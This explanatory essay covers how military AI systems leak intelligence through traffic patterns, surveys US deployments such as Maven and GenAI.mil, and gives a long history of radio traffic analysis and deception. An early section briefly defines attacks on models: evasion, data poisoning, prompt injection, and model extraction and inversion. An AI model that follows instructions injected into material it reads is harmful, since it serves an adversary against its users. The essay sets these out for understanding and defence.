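# Intelligence leakage and new attack surfaces in military AI

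## What does it mean for a military AI system to leak?

Traffic analysis is the practice of drawing intelligence from the pattern of someone's communications without reading the messages. It became a major source of military intelligence in the First World War, when armies and navies began to depend on radio and anyone within range could hear a transmission, even if a cipher hid its meaning. Traffic analysts study a message's externals, which are everything an observer can record without reading it, such as when it was sent, how long it was, who sent it and by what route. Encryption protects a message's content but does much less to hide its externals, because a network needs some of them to deliver the message.

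*The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013), a booklet from the US National Security Agency, explains the difference between codebreaking and traffic analysis by comparison with a letter. A codebreaker works on what is inside the envelope, while a traffic analyst works on the address, return address and date stamp. Someone who saw only a person's envelopes could identify their bank, employer, doctor and friends, and tell how often they were in touch with each. A run of letters from doctors and insurers would suggest a serious illness, and many from collection agencies would suggest debt.

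Military networks reveal more than household post does, because their shape tends to follow the chain of command. Borrmann and colleagues give the example of a controlling radio station and its outstations, which may correspond to a division and its regiments, so a record of who calls whom can also show how a force is organised. An analyst can sometimes deduce something from a few messages, but can generally infer more from heavier traffic. Both points apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which adds a great deal of automatic traffic to networks that armed forces already use.

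American security rules define a "leak" as a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media and a "spill" as an accidental one (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). The looser engineering sense is more useful here, in which a system leaks when an outsider can learn something from it that its owner did not mean to reveal. By that definition, a military AI system can leak even if its encryption holds and all its users follow the rules.

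### Models, and where they run

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical settings that a computer has adjusted using examples, a process called training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model may, for example, label vehicles in aerial photographs. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and a prompt is the input a user gives a language model. An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and takes steps itself, calling tools, data sources or other models. Agents matter for leakage because, while one question to a chatbot produces roughly one exchange, one instruction to an agent can set off many exchanges with several other systems. Each of those exchanges has its own externals.

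Cloud computing runs inference in a remote data centre that many users reach over a network, so every request crosses a link that somebody may be able to watch. Edge computing puts the machine close to the sensor or the user, perhaps in a vehicle or a shipping container. That shortens or removes the link, but it also places the hardware, with the model on it, where an enemy might detect or capture it. The US Department of Defense wants both. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the department's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, described plans for government-owned data centres and for computing "containerized at the edge". Mazol also said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

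A signature is any observable trace by which someone can recognise a unit or a system, such as radio, heat, network traffic or habit. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American formations must expect to be "tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). The attack surface is broader and includes every point at which an adversary can observe, influence or enter a system, so it grows with each new user, password, stored file and software connection. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody centres his case against rapid adoption on this growth. He is arguing from what could go wrong, and he grants that no catastrophic breach has followed so far.

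### Watching and interfering

An adversary can observe a system passively by collecting radio emissions, recording network traffic or studying how a force behaves over weeks. Because this doesn't change the system or make it malfunction, the owner may never find out. In computer security, a side channel is an unintended source of information, such as timing or packet size, that remains when the content is protected. Fingerprinting means recognising a system, a model or a task from its characteristic pattern of traffic or behaviour.

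Active interference changes something, and it comes in several forms:

- Evasion alters what a model receives at the moment of use so that it misclassifies it. The camera may record a vehicle perfectly well and the model may still label it as something else.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns or on which it relies. The damage may happen long before anyone puts the model to use.
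- Prompt injection places instructions in material that a language model takes in, such as a document or a web page, so that the model follows them in place of its user's.
- Theft can mean copying data or the files that make up the model. In model extraction an adversary builds a copy, or learns how the model decides, by querying it many times. In model inversion the adversary recovers information about the training data from the model itself.

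Watching a system and interfering with it sometimes overlap. A thief who extracts a model by querying it has to interact with it, yet each query may look like ordinary use. Observation can also help an adversary interfere later, since an adversary who knows which model a force relies on can look for that model's weaknesses.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum better known as NSPM-11, defines AI security as protection of the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. Observation and theft threaten confidentiality, while evasion and poisoning threaten integrity, meaning that the system still runs but gives wrong answers. The memorandum applies the definition to a "technology stack" of chips, cloud services, networking, data pipelines, models and applications. The stack does not include the habits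 of the people who use the system, although users' habits have always been a large part of what traffic analysts study.

### From sensor to commander

In simplified form, a military AI system is a chain of four links. A sensor, such as a camera on a drone, records a scene. A network carries the recording to a computer, where a model labels what the recording shows and perhaps ranks the results by importance. A commander looks at the output, decides what to do, and sends the decision back out as an order.

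| Link | What an outsider might observe | What an outsider might influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its presence, position, emissions and pattern of use | The scene it records, for example through decoys |
| Network | The timing, size, route and endpoints of the traffic | Whether and when data arrives, or the data itself after a break-in |
| Model | Traffic to and from it, and its answers if the outsider can query it | The data it learned from and the documents it consults |
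| Commander | Movements, strikes and their timing | Which reports reach the commander, and how far the commander trusts them |

Encryption protects the middle of this chain better than its ends, because it cannot hide a drone overhead or a strike. An outsider who sees many scenes and the responses to them can try to infer the rule that connects them, without access to the network. Data entering the chain also influences the decisions at its end. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, point out that AI systems filter information and so shape the options that commanders consider. A falsehood that enters at the sensor can therefore reach the commander as an ordinary item on a ranked list.

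Real systems are more complicated than this chain. They have many sensors, several models and more than one commander, and agents may call on other systems at any step. The chain is still useful for working out where a particular weakness sits and whether it involves watching the system or interfering with it.

### Military AI at the end of 2026

The best-documented deployments are American. The largest in combat is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. Harper reports that Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The Marine Corps widened its own access from 1 October,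 according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. This kind of consolidation leaves fewer systems to defend, but a breach of any one of them can expose more.

Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These figures are good evidence that AI is now part of the targeting process, but poor evidence of how well it works, because they do not separate the targets that software proposed from those that analysts found and do not include an error rate.

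American forces used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as well as Claude in the strikes. In June 2026, a US government legal brief disclosed the use of Grok, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), which carried an AFP report. The brief defended the gas turbines that power a data centre, and nobody had to intercept anything to learn from it which model a military system contained.

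The other large American system is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added ChatGPT and Grok by the end of August 2026. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September, and roughly half a million used it almost daily, according to remarks by Mazol reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The two counts conflict, so it is safest to say only that well over a million people have tried the platform. Users also built "hundreds of thousands" of agents with it in the first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified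 Networks AI Agreements*.

The War Department (2025) announced at the launch of GenAI.mil that every tool on the platform holds Impact Level 5 certification. Impact Levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified but sensitive material, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The grade mainly concerns content, and the pattern of use of a highly graded service might still reveal information to an outside observer. Mazol has said that the department will also extend frontier models, the most capable ones available, to its secret and top-secret networks.

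The number of suppliers on those classified networks has already grown. Claude had been among the only language models approved for them, through a 2024 arrangement in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the software and cloud services that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026). After a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a move from one vendor to eight. That comparison is rough because the eight include chip and cloud companies as well as model developers, and some were still settling terms on the day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them already had full authorisation. Each addition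 still brings more software and more outside staff into contact with networks that hold secrets.

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that the newest AI models reach the force "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying them (Department of War, 2026). He also told every component to keep catalogues of its data and system interfaces, and required officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. These data rules are meant to let developers and operators find and use data that used to be kept in separate stores, but they also let more people and programs reach any given item.

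President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. The memorandum sets out four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability). It gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise procurement so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, and to draft a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a 30-day deadline for fielding models to the memorandum, but its public text contains none. That deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy, which predates the order for a security baseline by five months.

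Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less about who runs these programmes. Its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the office's redesigned website names only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that spokespersons would not say who directs Maven. An organisation chart helps foreign intelligence services, but it also helps Congress and contractors find the person responsible, which is why the critics in Vincent's article wanted it restored.

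Other countries disclose even less. Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for a future in which AI is used in every kind of operation. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and observers into a shared map. Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. Russia and Ukraine both fly attack drones that can keep tracking a target with machine vision after jamming cuts the link to the operator, so an enemy may have no control signal to detect during the last part of the flight.

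## What could listeners learn from radio traffic they could not read?

Some attack drones can now do without radio links, but armies of the early twentieth century rarely could, because a headquarters on the move often had no other quick way to reach its units. When the First World War began, the French army could read few German messages and had no direction-finding equipment, but it still worked out much of how the German army in front of it was organised.

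French operators graded each German signal on a five-step scale from very loud to very weak, which gave a rough idea of distance. Analysts recorded which stations spoke to each other, and assumed that a station that always had the same correspondents served a higher headquarters. They assigned stations that sent messages "thick and fast" to the cavalry, and those that sent only a few to the slow-moving army corps and infantry divisions. The Germans made this easier by giving all the cavalry divisions of one corps call signs that began with the same letter. The French identified four main German groupings in this way, in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Woëvre and Lorraine, and unenciphered German messages later confirmed them. This account comes from *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a multi-part history that the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly* began publishing in 1987.

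### Rebuilding an army from its radio stations

Radio networks mirror the chain of command because messages have to pass between one level of command and the next, as Callimahos explains in *Introduction to Traffic Analysis*, an NSA training text. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Moorman, who organised the American radio intelligence service in France in 1917, wrote that "the grouping of stations betrayed the grouping of commands". Stations that work together form a net, and the station of the most senior headquarters usually controls it. A regiment's station may answer to the division in one net and control its own battalions in another. An analyst who found these shared stations could join the nets into a tree, with the highest headquarters at the top.

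The work began with a mass of intercepted traffic from unknown stations. Analysts sorted it by country and service, using the language of the operators' chat and the format of the messages, and drew a line between every two stations that had made contact. Several kinds of detail then helped them turn the lines into an army:

- A call sign is the short group of letters or digits by which a station identifies itself. Armies changed their call signs to confuse listeners, but often took the new ones from a table or formula. An analyst who worked out the system could predict the next set.
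- Each net used its own frequencies, typically higher ones by day and lower ones by night because of the way radio waves travel. If a station changed its call sign but kept its frequency, an analyst could match the new name to the old one.
- Many stations made contact at fixed times. Knowing the schedule saved an interceptor from listening to silence, and a station that kept to its old schedule after other changes remained recognisable.
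- Message headings carried a serial number, a degree of urgency, a length and, usually in code, the sender and addressee. One station might serve an infantry unit, an armoured unit and a helicopter unit at the same post, so an analyst who solved the address code learned which units were there as well as which station.
- Operators had habits. Each tapped out Morse code with a characteristic rhythm, known as a "fist", and some chatted in plain language between messages. A careless remark might name a unit that was about to move.

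No single detail settled much, so analysts relied on several agreeing. Callimahos gives the example of two call signs, TVI and ZYH, that seem to belong to separate nets. They use the same frequency, which suggests they may be one station. The evidence becomes strong if the serial numbers on their messages interlock and operators under both call signs mention the same commanding officer. The analyst can then merge the nets and identify the station as a headquarters that reports to its superiors as TVI and gives orders to its subordinates as ZYH.

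Analysts used the same reasoning to identify a known station after its call sign changed, as long as some features of its traffic stayed constant. German stations in the First World War often continued their old sequence of message numbers under a new call sign. The communications officer of the German 183rd Division put the time and word count at the end of each message instead of the beginning, so French analysts could identify the division under any call sign. Another station always sent "Can you hear all right?" before anything else.

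Once analysts had a diagram of the normal network, they could watch for changes. New contacts between stations might mean that a unit was about to move to another command, and a jump in traffic might mean preparations for an operation. In 1918 the German army used a cipher known as ADFGVX mainly for corps orders about an advance. J. R. Childs, an American codebreaker of the time, recorded that the number of these messages always rose noticeably several days before an operation, so the Allies could forecast roughly when some offensives would begin, even on days when they could not read the cipher.

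During the Vietnam War, American analysts used the volume of messages on a civilian network to anticipate North Vietnamese reinforcements. Recruits sent messages home on this network before setting out for the south, a journey of about four months, so when messages surged, analysts could expect more troops to arrive about four months later. Borrmann and colleagues call this contribution less precise than others, which seems fair, since analysts could estimate when troops would arrive and roughly how many, but not which units.

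### Finding the transmitter

Direction finding means measuring the bearing from which a radio signal arrives. One bearing gives a line on the map, and the transmitter lies somewhere along it. If a second receiver some distance away takes a bearing on the same signal, the two lines cross at a point called a fix. Analysts can check the fix with a third bearing. If the three lines nearly meet at a point, the fix is probably good, and if they form a large triangle, at least one bearing is wrong.

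Every bearing contains some error, and a given angle covers more ground the farther away the transmitter is. The sideways error is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angular error, or about one mile in every 57 for each degree:

| Distance to the transmitter | Error if the bearing is 1° out | Error if the bearing is 10° out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 miles | 0.5 miles | 5 miles |
| 100 miles | 1.7 miles | 18 miles |
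| 1,000 miles | 17 miles | 176 miles |

The last column is not an extreme case for early equipment. When the American cruiser *Marblehead* listened to Japanese naval manoeuvres in 1927, its bearings were routinely ten degrees out, according to the interwar part of *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*.

Each receiver's bearing is really a narrow wedge, so two receivers can only place the transmitter somewhere in the area where their wedges overlap. That area grows about fourfold if the transmitter is twice as far from both receivers. It also stretches into a long sliver if the receivers are close together, because the bearings then cross at a narrow angle. Direction finding therefore suited the trenches of the Western Front, where listeners could spread out along a line close to the enemy, much better than the Pacific.

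*Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) details the US Navy's trouble locating Japanese ships by radio in the Pacific. In late 1941 the Navy had direction-finding posts in Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians, over 2,000 miles apart, and they could rarely coordinate well enough to fix a ship's position. The station at Cavite, near Manila, often had only its own bearing. On 22 November it took a bearing of 28 degrees on the Japanese aircraft carrier *Akagi* and placed the ship at the port of Sasebo. Two days later it took the same bearing and placed the ship at Kure. The ports are nearly 200 miles apart but lie in almost the same direction from Manila, and the carrier was in neither.

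Sometimes listeners could not even tell which direction a signal came from. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, American operators on Oahu heard the Japanese carrier force transmit, but their equipment could not show whether the signal came from the north or the south. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, eventually sent search planes south, partly because of earlier reports of carriers there, but the Japanese were to the north.

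### What analysts achieved

The best-known figure for the success of traffic analysis is an estimate that it located 50 to 60 per cent of the German divisions and military groupings on the British front in 1917 and 1918. Borrmann and colleagues, in an NSA booklet, attribute the estimate to William Friedman, who had served in the American codebreaking section in France and later led the US Army's codebreakers. It fits other evidence that traffic analysis mattered, but it comes with no count of the units that analysts put in the wrong place. Like much of the published record, it also comes from someone in the profession. Most of the five people who wrote the booklet had themselves been traffic analysts.

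British analysts also used German radio traffic to predict flights by artillery-spotting aircraft. The British could then send fighters to intercept the aircraft and, if one got through, warn the troops below of possible shelling. Though modest, this use of the technique shows that even in 1917 the external features of radio traffic could quickly lead to a military response.

In the Pacific, traffic analysis mattered most when codebreaking stopped. On 1 August 1942, six days before American troops landed on Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands, the Japanese navy drastically changed its main operational code. That evening the keeper of the Pacific Fleet's command summary wrote: "We must depend almost entirely on traffic analysis to deduce the enemy deployment." Analysts had noticed a marked increase in Japanese activity in the Solomons and could tell which naval units were and were not involved.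 After the landings they gave advance warning of many of the night convoys bringing Japanese reinforcements down the island chain, and American forces attacked them. Borrmann and colleagues link the resulting losses to Japan's decision to leave Guadalcanal in February 1943. Traffic analysis was one cause among many in a six-month campaign, but the August entry is strong evidence of how much the fleet relied on it, because it was written at the time for the fleet's own use.

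Veterans writing later tend to claim more for traffic analysis. Station HYPO, a website on the history of naval codebreaking, credits traffic analysis rather than codebreaking with moving the American carriers towards Midway in 1942. Borrmann and colleagues say only that traffic analysis contributed to the warning and confirmed that the Japanese fleet was on its way.

During the Atlantic campaign, German submarines, or U-boats, often hunted in groups that Admiral Karl Dönitz directed from shore. To bring a group together, he needed the boats to report their own positions and the convoys they sighted, which they could do only by radio. By 1940 the US Navy's direction-finding stations on the East Coast were tracking U-boats, according to *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States* (Safford, 1952). Around May 1941, while the United States was still neutral, the US Navy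 and the British Admiralty began to exchange bearings.

Large Allied stations on land used these bearings to estimate the U-boats' approximate positions, which was enough to steer convoys around them and to find the supply submarines that refuelled them. Escort ships carried their own direction-finding equipment, with a range of up to about thirty miles. A ship with a single bearing could follow it until it sighted the submarine and then attack. This was practical because, at such short range, even a poor bearing leads to within a few miles of the target.

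Allied shipping losses averaged about 500,000 tons a month between January and September 1942, and Dönitz later had to shift his effort away from the North Atlantic. It is hard to say how much direction finding contributed to that change. The Allies were also reading German messages and using radar, sonar and longer-range aircraft, and Borrmann and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the contributions. Dönitz could not tell which of these methods was sinking his boats either.

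German listeners were also good at this work. They intercepted the radio traffic of British exercises for landings from the sea, reasonably assuming that a force will fight the way it practises. From this they deduced the size of the area the British planned to land on, the number of units in the first assault and how far inland the troops meant to get on the first day. An exercise need not reveal where the real landing will take place, however. In 1944 the Germans expected the main invasion near Calais, partly because of a false Allied radio network, but it came in Normandy.

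### Dak To, 1967

The warning before the battle of Dak To is unusually well recorded, because the analysts noted the signs in order. In October 1967 an American listening unit in the highlands of South Vietnam was following North Vietnamese stations that used low power and changed their call signs, frequencies and schedules every day. Its analysts first noticed a new command station that was busier than any other in the area and had just moved 77 kilometres. It communicated with Hanoi and with the most senior North Vietnamese headquarters in the south, and it worked at night when others were silent. Many other units were moving and changing the stations they reported to.

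The analysts suspected an attack but held back, because North Vietnamese forces normally scouted an area first and there was no sign that they had done so. The rest followed within eight days:

- On 23 October the scouting began. Analysts used the call signs, frequencies and schedules of the North Vietnamese military intelligence link, together with a direction-finding result, to place the coming attack near Dak To.
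- On 25 October they located the 32nd Regiment in the area, after a move of 100 kilometres.
- The 66th Regiment arrived on 27 October and the 174th on 30 October.

The unit reported that a major attack was likely near Dak To, probably between 30 October and 4 November. North Vietnamese forces adopted a simplified signals plan, as they regularly did just before combat, and a tactical command post took control of the fighting units. American aircraft struck, and two battalions landed on important hilltops.

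Some of the evidence came from messages in plain language, including instructions for scouting and an order to a subordinate unit to keep the operation secret, so Dak To is not a pure case of traffic analysis. The warning also did not prevent a hard battle, which lasted until late November and was among the largest of the war. Borrmann and colleagues nevertheless judge that the warning stopped the North Vietnamese from destroying two American brigades, as they had intended. The case shows how much the analysts gained from knowing the enemy's usual order of preparation, which let them recognise the missing step, wait for it and then commit to a date.

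### Jutland and the *Glorious*

Good analysis could still be lost or distorted before it reached the commander. On 30 May 1916, Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, used decoded messages and traffic analysis to warn that Admiral Reinhard Scheer would take the German fleet to sea early the next day. Admiral John Jellicoe sailed that evening with the British Grand Fleet. The next morning Rear Admiral Thomas Jackson, the director of naval operations, asked Room 40 about the call sign DK, which direction finding had placed in the port of Wilhelmshaven. The analysts correctly told him that it was Scheer's.

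Jackson left without asking anything more. To disguise his departure, Scheer used a different call sign when he went to sea and left DK with his headquarters ashore. The Admiralty nevertheless told Jellicoe that the German flagship was still in harbour. Jellicoe therefore delayed his advance, and the force under Vice Admiral David Beatty, nearly 70 miles ahead of him, ran into the German fleet on its own. The bearing on DK and its identification were both correct, but the Admiralty assumed that Scheer was where his call sign was. The analysts could have corrected that mistake if Jackson had explained why he was asking.

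The error did further harm that night, because Jellicoe had found out for himself that the Admiralty's report was false and stopped trusting what it sent him. According to Jutland 1916's *Decryption and Intelligence*, which draws on the historian Patrick Beesly, Room 40 passed at least sixteen useful decoded messages to the operations staff that night, but only three reached Jellicoe. He did not receive Scheer's request for airships to scout Horns Reef, which pointed to Scheer's route home. Jason Hines's reassessment of the battle, as summarised in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, also concluded that Room 40 had performed brilliantly and that the fault lay in distribution.

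Whether better use of this intelligence would have changed the result is less certain. Borrmann and colleagues suggest that it might even have altered the war. Admiral Bacon, a contemporary, argued that a fleet can force battle on an unwilling enemy only if it is faster and has enough daylight to catch up, or if it can get between the enemy and its harbour. Bacon's argument does not rule out theirs, because the decoded messages might have helped Jellicoe get between the enemy and its harbour.

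In 1940, British traffic analysts saw signs that German warships were moving towards the North Sea and were probably ready to fight. Some of these signs appeared as early as two weeks before the German battle cruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* surprised and sank the aircraft carrier HMS *Glorious*, which was bringing home aircraft and pilots during the British withdrawal from Norway. The Admiralty had little understanding of traffic analysis, dismissed the analysts' reports as unproven and did not warn the ship. The British learned of the sinking by reading German messages that reported it.

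Borrmann and colleagues think that a warned captain might have sent out patrols, or even attacked with torpedo planes. But the captain made serious mistakes of his own, and even with a general warning that German ships were at sea, he would not have known where he would meet them. The case is stronger evidence about the Admiralty, which took this kind of intelligence much more seriously afterwards.

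### Pearl Harbor

In October 1940, the US Chief of Naval Operations wrote to his Pacific commanders that "every major movement" of the Japanese fleet over the past ten years had been predicted. In the letter, which Safford reprints, he gave most of the credit to codebreaking and less to direction finding and traffic analysis. On 7 December 1941, six Japanese carriers attacked Hawaii without warning.

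One reason for the surprise was that the operation produced little radio traffic. The forces prepared in home waters, so couriers could carry the orders by hand, according to a Japanese officer whose account Station HYPO retells. Once at sea, the carriers kept radio silence while operators ashore sent false traffic in their names. Tokyo kept broadcasting orders to the force, but the ships did not reply. Joseph Rochefort, who ran the navy's radio intelligence centre in Hawaii, later said that analysis of Japanese naval traffic was good in October but that the usable material then dwindled. The Americans had no aerial reconnaissance of Japanese ports, and Japanese censorship and security closed off newspapers and observers as sources. An assessment at the end of November described American estimates of the Japanese fleet's location as "almost totally dependent" on radio intelligence.

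The other reason was that the analysts' picture of normal Japanese behaviour had gone out of date. Since 1927 the Americans had listened to exercises in which the main Japanese fleet waited near home for the US Navy to cross the Pacific. In January 1941 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto reversed the plan and decided to strike first. In April he grouped the carriers, which had been spread among several fleets, into a single command, the First Air Fleet. American analysts found a reference to it on 3 November but could not tell what it meant.

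When the carriers fell silent, the Americans explained it by what they had seen before. Kimmel testified that he did not regard the silence as unusual because there had been seven periods of similar uncertainty in the previous six months. Edwin Layton, his intelligence officer, recalled that nobody was addressing messages to the carriers either, which he took to mean that they were staying at home. Rochefort later described this as self-deception. Hanyok accepts that this is partly true, but adds that the analysts also had a handful of false transmissions that looked genuine and fitted what they already believed.

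### When traffic analysis works

For years before Pearl Harbor, American officers listened to Japanese exercises and learned what traffic analysis depended on. One condition was that a force be controlled centrally by radio. After the 1927 manoeuvres, the commander of the US Asiatic Fleet reported that radio silence was impossible for the Japanese because Tokyo exercised central control, and that they could not radically change their codes, call signs and addresses without disrupting their own communications. The U-boats later had the same difficulty. The force that attacked Pearl Harbor avoided it because its commanders could meet in person beforehand and its ships did not need to reply to headquarters afterwards.

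Listeners also needed the traffic to be regular. In 1933 Lieutenant Joseph Wenger of the US Navy ran an experiment to see how much field units could learn about Japan's manoeuvres without any codebreaking, using 36 men spread between a ship, Guam, the Philippines and Beijing. By mid-June the Guam station had an accurate picture of how the whole Japanese navy was organised, including a new Fourth Fleet made up largely of reserve ships. Codebreakers in Washington then checked the results against the messages, though they could read only about half of them. Wenger concluded that a navy can change its codes on the first day of a war, but its way of handling messages takes years to develop and is much harder to replace.

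In 1934 the Japanese shifted frequencies, reduced power, assigned call signs apparently at random and exercised closer to home. As a result, the Americans intercepted much less, though they still located the main Japanese forces. After the 1936 manoeuvres, the listening station in the Philippines complained that people had overstated how easy it was to identify secret call signs. Its own identifications had taken many hours, and operators' mistakes had helped most. Even so, the analysts gave 15 to 30 days' warning that the fleet was mobilising. Such measures seem to have hidden individual ships more easily than the movement of a whole fleet.

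Analysts also needed enough traffic to compare. In the Second World War, US Army analysts located every Japanese division south of Manchuria, mainly by studying messages between field units and their headquarters. They also tried to infer the movements of troops, ships and aircraft from changes in traffic volume at the busiest Japanese radio centres. The Second World War part of *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis* reports that this worked for only one convoy, the Take convoy of 1944. A busy centre's total traffic combines many activities, so the departure of one convoy may barely change it.

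Analysts needed time to build a baseline, a record of what was normal, and had to keep it up to date. With a good baseline, even silence could be informative. In 1970 American forces raided a prison camp at Son Tay in North Vietnam to free captured airmen. During the raid, an officer in the Pentagon announced an alert for MiG fighters. The NSA's representative insisted there were none, because analysts had identified every North Vietnamese pilot qualified to fly at night, knew where each was sleeping, and had heard no activity from those airfields. Within minutes the commander cancelled the alert. The camp was empty because the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners without American intelligence noticing.

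## How did armed forces hide or falsify their radio traffic, and how well did it work?

The planners of the Son Tay raid needed an RC-135, an aircraft that intercepts radio signals, over the Gulf of Tonkin during the raid. Such aircraft never flew there at night, so a night flight might have put the North Vietnamese on alert. According to Johnson (1995), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the officer in charge of signals support scheduled several night flights in the weeks beforehand so that one more would look ordinary.

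Armed forces have tried to protect their radio traffic by giving listeners less to record or by misleading them. Each method has made communication slower or less convenient, or has required extra equipment.

### Giving listeners less

An old frequency could reveal who was using a new call sign, so a careful force changed both at once. In the summer of 1944 the US Third Army followed German armoured divisions across France mainly by traffic analysis and direction finding. In October and November the Germans extensively changed their radio procedures, and the supply of intelligence fell sharply. It did not recover properly until January 1945, after the German offensive in the Ardennes had begun. Borrmann and colleagues note that the front had also gone quiet that autumn, so the new procedures were only part of the reason.

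Frequently changing call signs and frequencies did not always protect a force for long. Daily changes failed to hide the North Vietnamese build-up at Dak To. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong listeners could reportedly work out a complete new set of American call signs and frequencies in as little as six hours, and a South Vietnamese set in two. These times are best cases and come from captured soldiers and documents.

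Changing call signs could also lead to deaths. Maneki's *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War*, a collection of American participants' recollections, gives the example of helicopter rescue. American units kept the same call signs for it, which was poor security, but everyone knew exactly how to get help in an emergency.

Radio silence leaves a direction finder with no signal to measure. It suits a force that already has its orders, as the Japanese carriers did on the way to Pearl Harbor. But silent units cannot report what they find, ask for help or tell headquarters that the plan has gone wrong. If only the units preparing to attack stop transmitting, an analyst who knows the normal traffic may notice their silence.

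A navy can send orders to silent ships by one-way broadcast. A powerful shore station transmits to the whole fleet, and each ship copies everything and picks out its own messages. As long as the addresses are in cipher too, a listener cannot tell which ship an order is for or where that ship is. Tokyo reached its carriers this way in 1941. But the sender cannot be sure a message has arrived and may have to repeat it, and captains cannot ask what an unclear order means.

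When they had to report, German U-boats could use short signals, in which a few code letters stood for a whole standard report, so that they could stop transmitting before a direction finder got a bearing. The Allies responded with receivers that displayed a bearing almost instantly, and after that short signals protected the boats much less. The signals were also limited to messages that the codebook's compilers had foreseen.

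Padding hides real traffic among meaningless data or dummy messages. The KW-26, an American machine for encrypting teleprinter links, kept sending enciphered characters between messages, so a listener could not tell when a real message began or whether traffic had risen before an operation. A listener could still detect the link and locate its transmitters. Constant traffic also ties up a channel day and night and needs a machine at each end, which is easier to arrange between two bases than for a patrol.

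Spread-spectrum radio uses a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. In one version, frequency hopping, the sender and receiver switch frequencies together in an order known only to them, so a listener tuned to one frequency catches only fragments. Their clocks must closely match for this to work. The film actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented a hopping system in 1942 to stop an enemy from jamming radio-guided torpedoes. The US Navy did not use it during the war, and armies took up hopping radios only decades later. A listener whose receiver covers the whole band may still detect that a nearby radio is transmitting.

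All these measures depended on soldiers using them, and many did not. In Vietnam a portable encryption device for voice radio weighed 15 pounds, on top of a 25-pound radio, and its user had to wait for a beep before speaking. Helicopter pilots received an identification system that used a pad and pencil strapped to the knee, although flying took both hands and both feet. One of Maneki's interviewees knew naval commanders who locked their codes in a safe each month and destroyed them unused, because they feared having to account for a lost copy. Radio operators who found the official codes too slow invented their own. A prisoner told interrogators that his side could almost always break these improvised codes within six hours.

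### Sending false traffic

In the summer of 1918 British signallers kept up a pattern of messages that led the Germans to believe that Australian and Canadian units, some of the best troops on the British side, were still at the front in Flanders. The units moved to Amiens under radio silence and joined the attack that began on 8 August and crushed the surprised defenders. The false messages made the silence safer, because without them German analysts might have wondered where the units had gone. It is hard to say how much the messages contributed to the victory, because the British also attacked with hundreds of tanks and without the long bombardment that usually gave an offensive away.

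The Allies tried the same idea on a far larger scale in 1944. Their FORTITUDE plan aimed to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would land at the Pas-de-Calais, the shortest way across the English Channel, and that any landing in Normandy was a diversion. One part of the plan, QUICKSILVER, created an imaginary invasion force in south-east England, built around the First US Army Group under General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the invasion.

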